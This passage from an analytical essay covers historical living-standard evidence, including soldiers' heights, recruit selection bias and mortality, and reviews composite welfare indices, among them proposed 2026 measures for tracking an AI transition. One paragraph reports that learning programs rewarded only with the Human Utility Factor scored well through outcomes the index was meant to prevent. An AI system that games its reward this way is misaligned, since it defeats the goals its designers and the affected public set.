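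Workers can receive a steady share of income without having much influence, as in Britain between 1800 and 1840. Crafts estimates that labour's share of income was slightly higher at the end of that period than at the start. Trade unions were illegal for more than half of it, and most working men still could not vote in 1840.

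## Using health and body measurements as a check

Wages, price indices and income shares all come from market transactions. Some historians of industrialization wanted evidence from other sources, and from the 1980s many of them began using soldiers' heights. They reasoned that if British workers lived better after 1800, their children should have grown taller.

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2013), in *Problems of Sample-selection Bias in the Historical Heights Literature*, explain that a population's average height reflects net nutrition, which is the food children eat minus what their bodies use for hard work and fighting disease. If two children eat the same meals, the one who works in a mill or keeps catching infections will probably end up shorter. Genes explain much of the difference in height between individuals, but they change too slowly to make a national average fall by an inch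 in a generation.

Height can be compared over time without a price index, which would require deciding how much weight to give goods such as bread and cloth. It also reflects things that a man's wage leaves out, such as his wife's earnings from spinning or the quality of the local water. Most of the surviving measurements describe men, because they come from armies, prisons and some schools. Many armies turned away short recruits, so historians estimate the missing part of the height distribution by fitting a bell curve to the men above the minimum height.

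### Shorter recruits in growing economies

Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory collected the heights of recruits to the British Army and the Royal Marines, and of poor London boys whom a charity, the Marine Society, sent to sea. *Health, Height and Welfare*, a later review of the British evidence, concludes that average height rose slowly for men born between the mid-eighteenth century and the first quarter of the nineteenth, fell for those born in the second quarter, and rose again from the 1850s.

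The estimated average height of English men fell by about 1.5 inches, which seemed to support the pessimists' view more strongly than slow wage growth did.

But some recorded heights changed suspiciously fast. Between 1804 and 1812, the average height of young French men varied by no more than half a centimetre, while British recruits' average height fell by about 2 cm and quickly recovered. The economic historian John Komlos called the jumps among poor London boys "unreasonably abrupt" and blamed changes in recruitment. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Irish recruits were taller than English ones, although Ireland was poorer, and suggested that healthy young Irishmen had fewer good alternatives to enlisting.

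The American version is called the antebellum puzzle, after the decades before the Civil War. Komlos and A'Hearn (2019) point out in *Clarifications of a Puzzle* that average income grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860. Yet men born from the 1830s onwards seemed to be getting shorter. Komlos and A'Hearn attribute this to gains from growth going disproportionately to the better off, and to food, especially protein-rich food, becoming much more expensive relative to manufactured goods. A family could respond by buying more cloth and less meat. Other historians stress disease, which spread more easily as cities and transport networks grew.

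### How recruits can shrink when the population does not

Britain and the United States filled their armies mainly with volunteers, and Bodenhorn and colleagues argue that this could have produced the decline in recruits' average height. Healthy, well-fed children tend to become taller and more productive adults. Civilian employers pay more for productivity, while an army pays most privates about the same. When the economy grows, civilian pay therefore rises most for productive men, who tend to be taller. Fewer of them enlist, so the average recruit gets shorter.

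In a simple example, half of all men are 70 inches tall and half are 66 inches.

| | Tall men who enlist | Short men who enlist | Average recruit | Average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before civilian pay rises | 10% | 10% | 68.0 in | 68.0 in |
| After civilian pay rises | 4% | 10% | 67.1 in | 68.0 in |

Recruits have become almost an inch shorter, although the population has not changed. If better food had also made every man half an inch taller, the average recruit would still have shrunk by about 0.4 inches. In general,

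$$\Delta H_{\text{recruits}} = \Delta H_{\text{population}} + \Delta B$$

where $H$ is average height and $B$ is the gap between recruits and the population. A constant gap makes the level wrong but leaves the trend intact. A changing gap distorts the trend, and the recruits' heights alone do not reveal how much of the change it caused.

Historians usually correct for this by weighting. If labourers are overrepresented in an army, each one can be given less weight, but this works only if the labourers who enlisted were as tall, on average, as those who stayed at home. Within any occupation, the men with the worst health and prospects may have been the most likely to join, and historians cannot identify them from the records, a problem economists call selection on unobservables.

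Bodenhorn and colleagues simulated the process for a population with a fixed average height of 66 inches. When each extra inch of height raised civilian pay by two percentage points more than army pay, volunteers were 0.45 inches shorter than the population. With a gap of four points, they were 1.1 inches shorter. These differences are about as large as the historical declines.

The simulation also undermined a popular safeguard, in which researchers checked whether their soldiers' heights followed a bell curve, on the theory that selection would distort it. With 50,000 simulated soldiers and the larger pay gap, the check detected a problem only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate when there is no selection.

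Modern evidence supports this mechanism. Research by Simon and Warner on the US military between 1996 and 2005 implies that when a state's unemployment rate rises by a tenth (from 5% to 5.5%, for example), the supply of recruits with high test scores rises by about 4% and the supply of all recruits by about 2%, so the mix of volunteers changes with the job market.

### Conscripts compared with volunteers

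Under near-universal conscription, officials measured almost every young man, including those who never served. If industrialization really made people shorter, conscripts' heights should have fallen too. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017), Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz reviewed 101 studies containing 169 samples from 40 countries. They counted a "reversal" whenever average height fell by at least 1 cm within a decade.

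| Type of sample | Share with at least one reversal |
|---|---|
| Conscripts | 20% |
| Volunteer soldiers | More than half |
| Students | More than half |
| Prisoners | 70% |
| Others, such as runaway slaves and passport applicants | A third |

The conscript samples covered more decades on average, which gave them more chances to show a reversal. After adjusting for time covered, sample size, region and period, Bodenhorn and colleagues estimated that volunteer samples were 45 percentage points more likely than conscript samples to show one.

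Countries with conscription may also have differed in ways that these adjustments miss. France, for example, urbanized slowly, which would have limited disease. Comparisons within one country avoid this problem, and several support the critique. Swedish militia records, which cover nearly all men, show only a brief dip in height of half a centimetre in the late 1830s, while records of a separate Swedish force, apparently made up of volunteers, show a sharp decline for men born in the 1840s. At the École Polytechnique, an elite French school, students' average height fell sharply in the 1820s and 1830s while that of French conscripts kept rising. American military volunteers born around 1950 seemed shorter than those born earlier, but a random sample of the population shows no dip.

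### A test for changing selection

Bodenhorn and colleagues also devised a test that needs only the recruits' records. Men stop growing by their early twenties, so among men born in 1839, those who enlisted at 23 should be as tall, on average, as those who enlisted at 24. If the averages differ, height must have been related to when men enlisted.

In Union Army records from the American Civil War, men who enlisted late were between half an inch and nearly an inch shorter than men born in the same year who enlisted earlier. This is strong evidence of selection, but it does not show that the trend in height across birth years is wrong. If late recruits were shorter by the same amount whatever their birth year, a historian could adjust for the year of enlistment.

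A stricter version of the test therefore checks whether the pattern differs between birth years. If it does, there is no simple correction. The British Army data failed this version in every form that Bodenhorn and colleagues tried. The Union Army data passed with the ages that soldiers gave on enlisting but failed with ages calculated from recorded birth dates. The data also passed for a smaller group of soldiers whose two ages matched.

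The test can reveal selection but cannot correct for it. A failed test also does not prove the trend is wrong, because several biases could cancel out, though that is not a safe assumption.

### The reply and a corrected estimate

Komlos and A'Hearn accept that later Union recruits were shorter, which an American scientist had already reported in 1869, but they object to the inference drawn from it. The birth dates that made the army fail the strict test came from pension applications filed decades later, when veterans could gain money by overstating their age. When the ages given at enlistment are used instead, the effect of joining late is about the same for every birth year.

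Their best evidence comes from comparing men of different ages who enlisted within the same 90 days, too short a time for civilian pay or patriotic feeling to change much. In all three such periods with enough recruits, the youngest men were 0.4 to 0.8 inches shorter than those born in 1831. The comparison would mislead if the army had attracted unusually tall men of 30 and unusually short men of 23, but census records suggest the opposite. Soldiers aged 23 owned about 60% as much wealth as other Northern white men of their age, and soldiers aged 30 only about 45%. The older soldiers seem to have come from a poorer part of their generation than the younger ones did, so the true decline in height could be larger than the measured one.

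Changes in army pay also count against the critique. Including bounties, pay rose from 64% of urban civilian wages to 103% during the war, which should have attracted taller men, yet recruits got shorter. Komlos and A'Hearn think patriotism drew men from every class at first and then faded. This answers the argument about pay, but it also confirms that the mix of volunteers can change quickly for reasons that don't show up in wage data.

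They also cite an estimate that American food production fell by 11% in calories and 18% in protein between 1840 and 1850. If this is right, shorter children would not be surprising, though it is hard to infer what people ate from what farms produced.

In *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, Ariell Zimran (2018) tried to measure and remove the bias. Zimran linked soldiers born between 1832 and 1860 to their childhood census records and compared them with a random sample of other boys. The older men had mostly joined the Union Army, in which nearly half of those eligible served at some point. The younger ones could join only the small peacetime army, which took about 2% and drew on poorer men. When historians combined the two groups into one height series, part of the change they measured came from the switch between armies.

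To correct for what the census does not show, Zimran needed something that affected enlistment but not height, and he chose Abraham Lincoln's share of each county's vote in 1860. If two counties had similar farms, families and wealth but only one supported Lincoln, many kinds of men would enlist there, while enlistment in the other county would appeal mainly to men with poor health and few prospects. If recruits from that second county were shorter, the difference would indicate how strongly selection affects height. Zimran used this relationship to estimate the bias for each birth year.

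Zimran found that average height fell by 1.29 inches without the correction for selection and by 0.64 inches with it. Selection therefore produced about half of the apparent fall, though the corrected decline was still statistically distinguishable from zero. Komlos and A'Hearn say his published article gives a larger corrected decline of 0.94 inches, perhaps because they prefer to measure from peak to trough.

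Zimran's result depends on the vote for Lincoln being unrelated to height after controlling for wealth, farming and similar factors. Mroz objected to an early version of the work, arguing that the method can fail when several separate filters determine who enters a sample. For example, men had to enlist, and then Zimran had to find them in the census.

Even so, a modest American decline is the most likely reading, because Zimran found one and so did Komlos and A'Hearn, using a different method. The review of conscripts is also compatible with a decline. A fall of 0.64 inches over 28 years is about 0.6 cm per decade, which would be too slow to count as a reversal if it was gradual. The size and timing of the British decline are less certain, because the British records failed every version of the strict test and nobody has corrected them in the same way.

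### What death records add

Burial registers avoid the selection problem in recruits' records, which cover only people who chose to enlist. The standard estimates of English life expectancy, by Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield, rise from about 1760 to 1820 and then stay roughly level until the 1870s. But the estimates use parishes that include no large town except London, and pessimists expected conditions to be worst in large towns.

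Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s because fast-growing industrial towns neglected housing and sanitation. Davenport (2020) points out in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* that their evidence for the fall in the 1830s came entirely from Glasgow. Paul Huck found that infant mortality also rose in nine industrializing parishes in northern England, though by less than historians have found for children aged one to four.

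Davenport checked whether the same thing happened in places with little industry. In Morchard Bishop, a remote farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37. In the wider district around it, the figure was 86 in 1838–44. The district was no more densely populated than the parish, so the comparison is reasonable, if imperfect. The death rate among young children fell between the early 1840s and the 1860s in only half of 14 large towns, so the 1840s were not an unusually deadly decade for towns in general.

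She concludes that young children's mortality rose in both towns and the countryside from about 1830 and stayed high until about 1870. Scarlet fever probably contributed, since it became more virulent around 1830 and less so around 1870, apparently for reasons unrelated to living conditions. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, and she replied in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*. Conditions in industrial towns alone can't easily explain her evidence from rural districts.

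Heights and death rates mostly moved in the same direction. Both improved before about 1820, and both suggest that childhood became less healthy in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Heights began to recover with men born in the 1850s, while death rates among young children began to recover around 1870. Even where the two measures match, the cause could be disease. Smallpox vaccination saved many lives after 1800 without raising wages, and scarlet fever could have killed some children and stunted others whatever their parents earned.

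National death rates can also rise while both towns and countryside become healthier, if a growing share of people live in the less healthy of the two. For example, if life expectancy rises from 30 to 31 years in towns and from 42 to 43 in the countryside while the urban share of the population grows from 30% to 50%, the national average falls from about 38.4 to 37.

### What made these measures useful

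Heights and deaths were useful because they did not depend on markets. They could reveal harm that a correct real wage series missed, as when a family earned more but its children drank dirty water. They were also hard to manipulate. A government that wanted taller citizens would have had to feed children better or keep them healthier. The information recorded alongside them was easier to manipulate, as the veterans' pension ages show.

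The greatest weakness of health and body measurements as a warning is delay. The height of a 23-year-old man who enlisted in 1861 reflected his living conditions since about 1838, and a child born in 2026 will not reach adult height until the 2040s. Deaths respond much sooner to an epidemic, but a bad diet or long-term stress may take decades to kill.

Good health also does not show that people have any influence. Komlos and A'Hearn do not expect to find the antebellum decline in nutrition among enslaved Americans, because slave owners had a financial reason to keep the people they held well fed. People with almost no control over their lives could therefore escape a decline that affected free workers.

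### Candidates for an AI transition

| Indicator | Typical delay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy by education or income | Months to decades | Deaths are hard to hide | The groups change over time |
| Deaths from suicide and drugs | Months | Respond quickly to a crisis | Drug supply and changes in recording |
| Surveys of mental health | Weeks | Detect distress before it kills | People's willingness to report it changes |
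| Sleep | Days | Responds to work and stress | More sleep can be good or bad news |
| Children's height and weight | A few years | Schools can measure nearly everyone | Many possible causes |

American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Deaths from drug overdoses fell by about a quarter that year, to roughly 80,000. The supply of fentanyl and access to treatment are more obvious explanations for that fall than the rapid spread of AI use at the time, so we should be cautious about crediting AI for it, or blaming AI if overdoses rise again.

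The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that the gap in adult life expectancy between Americans with and without a four-year degree grew from under three years in 1992 to more than six in 2019. Chatbots cannot have caused a gap that opened so early. Part of it may come from selection, because as more people graduate, those without degrees become a smaller and probably more disadvantaged group, like the recruits after civilian pay rose. Comparing the least educated quarter of each generation would reduce this problem. Grouping people by income has a different flaw, because low income is both a cause and a result of illness.

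The gap in death rates between graduates and non-graduates could also mislead during an AI transition. If AI harms graduates' careers and health first, the gap will narrow because the better-off group is doing worse. Analysts should therefore publish both groups' death rates alongside the gap.

Young people's mental health worsened before chatbots were common. In the CDC's national survey of high school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 30% in 2013 to 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023. A rise after 2023 would be worth investigating, but a trend measured from 2013 would include a decade of changes that had other causes.

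Sleep is harder to interpret. A worker may be glad to sleep longer after losing a night shift to automation, or may sleep longer because losing a career has led to depression. Time-use surveys that also cover work and mood are more informative than hours of sleep alone. Smartwatch data are plentiful, but they cover only people who buy smartwatches, who may not be representative of the population.

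Children's growth is the closest modern equivalent of soldiers' height, and schools can avoid the selection bias in recruits' records by measuring whole year groups, as England does at the start and end of primary school. Height at age five is also available about fifteen years sooner than adult height. Weight has become harder to interpret, because a heavier child is not necessarily better nourished. UNICEF estimated in 2025 that more of the world's school-age children were obese than underweight.

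None of these national figures yet shows an effect of AI, good or bad. To find one, researchers could follow Davenport by looking for the same change where the suspected cause is weak. If teenagers' sleep worsens just as much in places where few of them use chatbots, chatbots are probably not the main cause. For job losses, researchers could link employment and health records and compare the health of people in occupations that adopted AI early with that of similar people in occupations that did not, starting several years before adoption. A gap that appeared only after adoption would be much better evidence than a national trend.

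### AI users as the new recruits

Companies and researchers can easily survey people who use AI, but the mix of people who choose to use it changes as the technology spreads. Suppose half the population is content and scores 8 out of 10 for well-being, while the other half is struggling and scores 4. At first, 20% of the content half and 5% of the struggling half use a chatbot, so the average user scores 7.2. A few years later, 60% of each half uses it, and the average user scores 6.0. Average well-being among users has dropped by 1.2 points, even though nobody feels worse.

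Online survey panels have a problem even closer to the army's, because they usually pay people a little to take part. A translator who has lost clients to AI has more time for surveys and needs the money more. If many such people join, measured distress will rise faster in the panel than actual distress does in the population. Weighting by age, sex and occupation will not fix this if the translators who join are worse off than those who don't.

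An analyst can adapt the test for soldiers by using a characteristic that AI cannot have changed. Among people born in 1990, those who joined a panel in 2024 and those who joined in 2026 should have had similar school grades and similarly educated parents. If the two groups differ, the panel's membership has changed and its trend is suspect. Similar results would not prove the trend right, because newcomers could still differ in ways that nobody asked about.

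It is more reliable to survey a random sample of the whole population, including people who never use AI, and to try hard to reach those who do not reply. Anthropic's interviews with 80,000 chatbot users can show what some users worry about, but a few thousand people chosen at random in this way would be a better guide to whether the public is becoming more worried.

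## Combining several indicators into one verdict

When indicators disagree, somebody has to decide how much each one matters. If household income rises by 30% while health worsens by 10% on some agreed scale, an index that weights the two equally shows a gain of 10%. An index that gives income a weight of 0.2 and health a weight of 0.8 shows a loss of 2%. With these figures, the verdict changes from a gain to a loss when income's weight falls below 0.25.

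Every composite index, meaning one number made by weighting several indicators, depends on a choice like this. In industrial Britain, wages, working hours, heights and death rates often moved in different directions, so the weights can determine whether an index supports the optimists or the pessimists.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which averages life expectancy, education and income. Crafts (1996), in *The Human Development Index*, used the UN's 1994 formula to extend the index back to 1870. It expresses each component as the distance a country has travelled between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

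$$\text{HDI} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{e-25}{85-25} + \frac{1}{3}\left(2L + \frac{S}{15}\right) + \frac{y-200}{5385-200}\right]$$

Here $e$ is life expectancy at birth, $L$ is the proportion of adults who can read and write, $S$ is the average years of schooling, and $y$ is income per person in 1990 dollars. Americans in 1870 had a life expectancy of 44 years, 75% literacy, 4.8 years of schooling and an income of $2,457. The three components come to 0.317, 0.607 and 0.435, and their average is 0.453.

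Even when the components of an index have equal weights, their minimum and maximum values set a rate of exchange between them. Crafts calculates that $15.56 of extra income raises the index as much as 0.18 years of extra life does, so one year of life counts the same as about $86 of annual income. That was 12% of the average income in Japan in 1870 and less than 3% in the United Kingdom. If the UN had set the maximum life expectancy at 100 instead of 85, a year of life would have been worth $69. Crafts calls these trade-offs arbitrary and notes that the index also gives zero weight to everything it omits.

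The index can still show something that income alone does not. India scored 0.382 in 1992, almost the same as Germany in 1870, although German income per person had been about 40% higher. Medicine and public health had improved so much by then that people in poor countries could live longer than people in the richest countries once did.

*Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution* (Crafts, 1997) combines several indicators of living standards during Britain's industrialization, and the verdict depends on their weights. The weights matter most between 1830 and 1850, when real wages were rising but more young children died and boys born in those decades grew up to be shorter men. An index dominated by wages will show progress over these years, while one that gives enough weight to children's health will show decline.

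Crafts leaned towards the optimists. He argued that historians had given heights too much importance, and that one could care about the quality of life without taking a gloomy view of the period. The worst feature he found was urban mortality, which he linked to the difficulty of paying for local public goods. *Health, Height and Welfare*, by contrast, found that the main trends in a modified HDI supported its conclusions from heights. Both results depend partly on which components each author chose.

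The 1994 formula would work poorly for a rich country going through an AI transition. Above a threshold, extra income adds less and less to the score, and eventually almost nothing. The United States already scored 0.925 out of 1 in 1992. A large rise or fall in American consumption would hardly change the country's score.

### Consumption-equivalent welfare

An alternative is to derive the weights from what people would give up. Consumption-equivalent welfare asks what change in consumption would be worth as much to a person as all the changes in consumption, health, leisure and inequality together. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow developed the standard version in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). In its simplest form, comparing period 0 with period 1, the formula is

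$$\log \lambda = \frac{e_1-e_0}{e_0}\,u_1 + \log\frac{c_1}{c_0} + v(\ell_1)-v(\ell_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2\right)$$

$$u_1 = \bar{u} + \log c_1 + v(\ell_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_1^2$$

The result, $\lambda$, is the factor by which consumption in period 0 would have to change to make life then as good as life in period 1. If $\lambda$ is 1.15, the changes are worth as much as a 15% rise in consumption. The other symbols are:

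- $e$, life expectancy
- $c$, average consumption per person
- $\ell$, leisure time, and $v(\ell)$, the value people place on it
- $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, which is larger when consumption is less equal
- $u_1$, the value of a year of life in period 1
- $\bar{u}$, a constant that sets how much being alive is worth compared with consuming more

Because the formula uses logarithms, an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor person than to a rich one. Inequality therefore lowers the total, even though the formula has no separate penalty for it. Someone who did not know whether they would be rich or poor would accept a somewhat lower average in return for less inequality.

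In the following invented case, consumption rises by 30%, people work less, inequality grows and life expectancy falls by two years. Consumption starts at 1 and $\bar{u}$ is 5.

| | Before | After | Contribution to log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, $c$ | 1.00 | 1.30 | +0.262 |
| Value of leisure, $v(\ell)$ | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.050 |
| Spread of consumption, $\sigma$ | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.051 |
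| Life expectancy, $e$ | 80 | 78 | −0.122 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.139** |

A year of life after the change is worth 5 + 0.262 − 0.15 − 0.231 = 4.88. Life expectancy is two years, or 2.5%, shorter, so the loss from shorter lives is 0.025 × 4.88 = 0.122. The total gives a $\lambda$ of 1.15, an overall gain of 15%, which is half of the 30% gain in consumption. If life expectancy had fallen by four years, the overall gain would have been less than 2%.

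This method still depends on a weight, $\bar{u}$, that the data do not determine. The gain in the example is 21% with a $\bar{u}$ of 3 and 7% with a $\bar{u}$ of 8. Researchers usually set $\bar{u}$ from evidence on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. This is better than picking a maximum and minimum for convenience, but workers may not know the risks they run, and those with few alternatives may accept low pay for them. The method improves on the HDI because critics can say what the disputed number means and look for evidence about it.

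### England before and after 1800

*Optimism or pessimism?* (Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) applies this approach to English workers between 1760 and 1850, combining real wages, life expectancy, annual working time and income inequality. Life expectancy rose by five years before 1800 and then stagnated. Working time rose from roughly 2,500 hours a year to 3,200.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1850 |
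|---|---|---|
| Real wages | Fell by almost 0.3% a year | Rose, and contributed most of the gain |
| Life expectancy | Rose, enough to offset the fall in wages | Contributed little |
| Working time | Rose steeply, reducing welfare | Stopped rising |
| Inequality | Rose, reducing welfare | Stayed high |
| **Welfare** | **Fell by about 0.3% a year** | **Rose by almost 0.7% a year** |

Longer lives made up for lower wages before 1800, so longer hours and greater inequality must account for the whole decline in those years. An analyst who looked only at wages and life expectancy would have concluded that workers were no worse off. The HDI, which leaves out hours and inequality, shows a clear improvement over the same period.

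Welfare rose 22% between 1760 and 1850, or a little over 0.2% a year. GDP per person rose by more over the same period, and it improved slightly before 1800, while the welfare index fell. Wages alone understate the welfare gain over the full period. Gallardo Albarrán (2022) notes in *Industrialization, health and human welfare* that better health added more to welfare between 1760 and 1850 than higher wages did.

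These results are less firm than they look in a table. *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2016) found gains until the 1810s, almost entirely from health, whereas the later article found that welfare fell until 1800. The Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850* summarizes a related analysis in which health worsened in the 1840s and wellbeing stopped improving. All of these analyses find that wages alone are a poor guide, but they disagree on which decades were good.

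Disputes about the component data also affect the index. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that yearly incomes rose by 46% between the 1770s and the 1840s, so an index using their estimates could well give a more optimistic result. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong acknowledge leaving out education, pollution and the social costs of the factory system, and they suspect that workers' lives did not change substantially until after 1850.

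### The Gini-adjusted GDP index

Two indices proposed in 2026 are meant for monitoring automation as it happens. An independent researcher, Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, suggests adjusting GDP per person for inequality and prices, using only figures that official agencies publish every year:

$$\text{GAGI}_t = \frac{(1-G_t)\,Y_t/\pi_t}{(1-G_{2010})\,Y_{2010}/\pi_{2010}}$$

$Y$ is GDP per person in constant dollars, $\pi$ is the consumer price index, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). A combined value below 1 is supposed to mean that prosperity has fallen since 2010.

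The formula has a serious flaw because it removes inflation twice. It takes GDP in constant dollars, which already excludes inflation, and divides it by the consumer price index. If all prices rose by 40% and nothing else changed, GAGI would fall from 1 to 0.71, although nobody would be poorer. Kandasamy replies that the price index used to adjust GDP covers what a country produces, while the consumer price index covers what households buy. That is true, but GAGI should then correct only by the ratio between the two indices, which is usually a small adjustment, rather than divide by the whole consumer price index.

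Kandasamy reports that GDP has outpaced GAGI in all seven G7 countries since 2010 and that the gap widened after 2022, when companies began adopting generative AI. Consumer prices were also rising unusually fast in those years. By a rough calculation from the paper's US figures, the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers the index by 3%, while the 24.6% rise in consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by 20%. Double deflation therefore probably accounts for most of the gap. Kandasamy does not claim that AI caused the gap, and acknowledges not having tried a version that deflates only once.

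The same problem affects the paper's business-as-usual scenario, which Kandasamy presents as an illustration of what is at stake, not a forecast. In this scenario, GAGI falls to 0.85, a level chosen to illustrate a danger threshold, by the early 2030s. The scenario assumes 3% inflation, which alone would reduce the index by 26% in ten years. The assumed increase in inequality, 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, would reduce it by about 2%.

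A corrected version, which divides GDP in current dollars by consumer prices once, could be useful. In the earlier example where output triples and one of ten households owns 90% of the capital, the other nine households' income rises by 55%. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.32 to 0.60, so the corrected index rises by 76%, which is much closer to those households' gain than the 200% rise in GDP.

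The corrected index would not show when growth fails to reach households. Statisticians usually calculate the Gini coefficient from household incomes, which exclude profits that a company keeps and spends on data centres. In the economy where GDP rose from 100 to 150 because firms built data centres, household consumption stayed at 70, yet the corrected index could rise by half. Using household disposable income in place of GDP would fix this, but the index would still omit health, working time and influence.

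### The Human Utility Factor

The second proposal is broader. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, argues that existing AI rules check individual systems but set no limit on what automation as a whole does to an economy. The proposed measure, HUF, multiplies three components called Agency, Wellbeing and Economic Stability:

$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E$$

$$A = \left[1-(1-\alpha-\beta)\frac{h_a}{T}\right]\rho\, I$$

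$$W = \left(\frac{h_f+\alpha h_a}{h_f}\right)^{\mu}\left(\frac{h_r+\beta h_a}{h_r}\right)^{\nu}$$

$$E = \frac{(1-G)\,Y}{(1-G_0)\,Y_0}\,\rho^{\gamma}$$

Automation takes over $h_a$ hours of a worker's week. Of these, a share $\alpha$ becomes time with family and a share $\beta$ becomes rest, adding to the $h_f$ and $h_r$ hours the worker already had. $T$ is the 55 hours a week that remain on working days after sleep, travel and chores. $\rho$ is the share of people with jobs. $I$ equals 1 if wages are at or above a living wage and falls in proportion when they drop below it. $G$ and $Y$ are inequality and GDP per person, and a zero marks their starting values. $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each factor counts.

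HUF would react sharply to job losses, because employment appears in both $A$ and $E$. With $\gamma$ at 1, a 10% fall in the share of people with jobs cuts the index by 19%. The index would also respond if wages fell below the living wage.

It could miss a large fall in wages above that floor. In an example using the paper's values for a country with moderate redistribution, automation takes over 10 of a worker's 40 hours, and the worker's family time rises from 7 hours to 10.5 and rest from 8 to 11.5. Real wages fall by 14% in the model but stay just above the living wage, so $I$ remains at 1 and HUF rises by 41%. Many people might accept that exchange, but others would want to know about the pay cut.

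The paper also derives a minimum value of $\alpha+\beta$ below which any automation does harm, and states that this minimum does not depend on $\mu$ and $\nu$, the weights on free time. The derivation is mistaken because it drops Wellbeing on the grounds that $W$ equals 1 when there is no automation, but the minimum depends on how fast $W$ changes at that point. With the paper's values for the United States and freed hours split evenly between family and rest, the full formula gives a minimum of about 0.20. Lowering the weights on free time from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the minimum to about 0.53, so a regulator who enforced such a threshold would be enforcing a judgement about the value of leisure.

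Kandasamy's simulation showed another weakness in HUF. Learning programs that received HUF as their only reward found ways to score well with high automation and little redistribution, a combination the index was designed to prevent. Kandasamy concludes that governments would need a separate legal minimum for redistribution. This conclusion is sensible, and it implies that a high score does not guarantee the outcome the index was meant to protect.

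"Agency" here consists of time, a job and adequate pay. It does not measure whether people could change a law, remove a government or redirect an industry, so a population with short hours, secure jobs and good wages would score well even if it had no such influence.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

Surveys of life satisfaction avoid the need for a formula for weighting indicators. People typically rate their lives from 0 to 10, each weighing income, health, family and everything else in their own way. Their answers can reflect losses that no official statistic covers, such as when a job still pays well but has become pointless.

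The economist Amartya Sen raised the main objection to satisfaction surveys, which is that people adapt. Someone who has been poor or powerless for years may stop hoping for more and report being fairly content. Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues (2008) followed people in Germany through major life events and found that most recovered from bereavement or divorce within a few years, while men who remained unemployed stayed much less satisfied. People therefore adapt to some losses more than others, and the unemployment result suggests that satisfaction surveys could detect lasting job losses.

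Life satisfaction surveys are likely to be worse at detecting gradual change than sudden change. For example, living conditions might worsen every year by the equivalent of 0.1 points on the satisfaction scale, while people judge their lives against expectations that close half of the gap with reality each year. Reported satisfaction would be 0.1 points below its starting level after one year and 0.15 points below after two. It would never fall more than 0.2 points below that level, even after twenty years, when conditions would be 2 points worse. A sudden loss of 2 points would be obvious in the first survey after it happened. How fast expectations adjust is an empirical question, but the slower the decline, the more easily adaptation can hide it.

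Adaptation distorts answers to questions about concrete facts less than it distorts reported satisfaction. Researchers can ask people whether they could find another job at the same pay within three months, or whether they put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. If satisfaction holds steady while these answers get worse, adaptation is a likely explanation.

### One index or a dashboard

Official work on measures beyond GDP has mostly moved towards dashboards, which show several indicators side by side without adding them up. The UN Statistics Division's chapter on well-being recommends a set of separate household measures. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members asked for an expert group to propose a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed the group in 2025. The pact set the General Assembly session ending in September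 2026 as the deadline for the group's recommendations, with negotiations between governments to follow. Even with an agreed list, countries would need years to collect comparable figures. The group's mandate concerns sustainable development in general, so its list is unlikely to include a measure of human influence over AI.

The best argument for a single index is that governments have to weigh gains against losses anyway. A minister who lets automation continue because incomes are rising has given income more weight than the indicators that are getting worse, and a published formula would make that choice visible. With twenty separate indicators, the minister can nearly always find one that has improved. Kandasamy adds that a regulator needs a simple number that can trigger action.

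Some evidence also suggests that composites contain information that income lacks. Crafts looked for countries whose HDI rank differed greatly from their income rank, and predicted that their income rank would later move towards their HDI rank. He was right in 13 of 17 cases. If each case were a coin toss, a result that good would occur about 2% of the time. But errors in the old income figures could produce the same pattern, because a country whose income was underestimated at one date would tend to rise in the ranking at the next.

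The argument for a dashboard is that indicators are often most informative when they move in opposite directions. Between 1760 and 1800, English wages fell while life expectancy rose. A composite of the two would have barely moved, hiding both a problem that needed a remedy and a success that deserved study. A dashboard also lets readers who value health more than income reach their own conclusion.

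A dashboard that shows each indicator separately is a better starting point for detecting harm than a single index, since a warning is of little use until somebody knows what has gone wrong. A welfare index is a useful addition if its compiler publishes the components, the results for several sets of weights, and the weight at which the verdict changes. The index rises whatever the weights if every component has improved, but if the verdict changes within the range of weights that people seriously defend, the evidence does not show whether welfare rose or fell.

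### Keeping influence out of the average

A welfare index that includes influence can still stay level when influence falls. A similar index in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization* (Prados de la Escosura, 2021) combines political freedom with health, education and income, starting in 1870. It uses a geometric average with equal weights, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for success in one component to compensate for failure in another. If freedom halved, a 26% rise in each of the other three components would leave the index unchanged.

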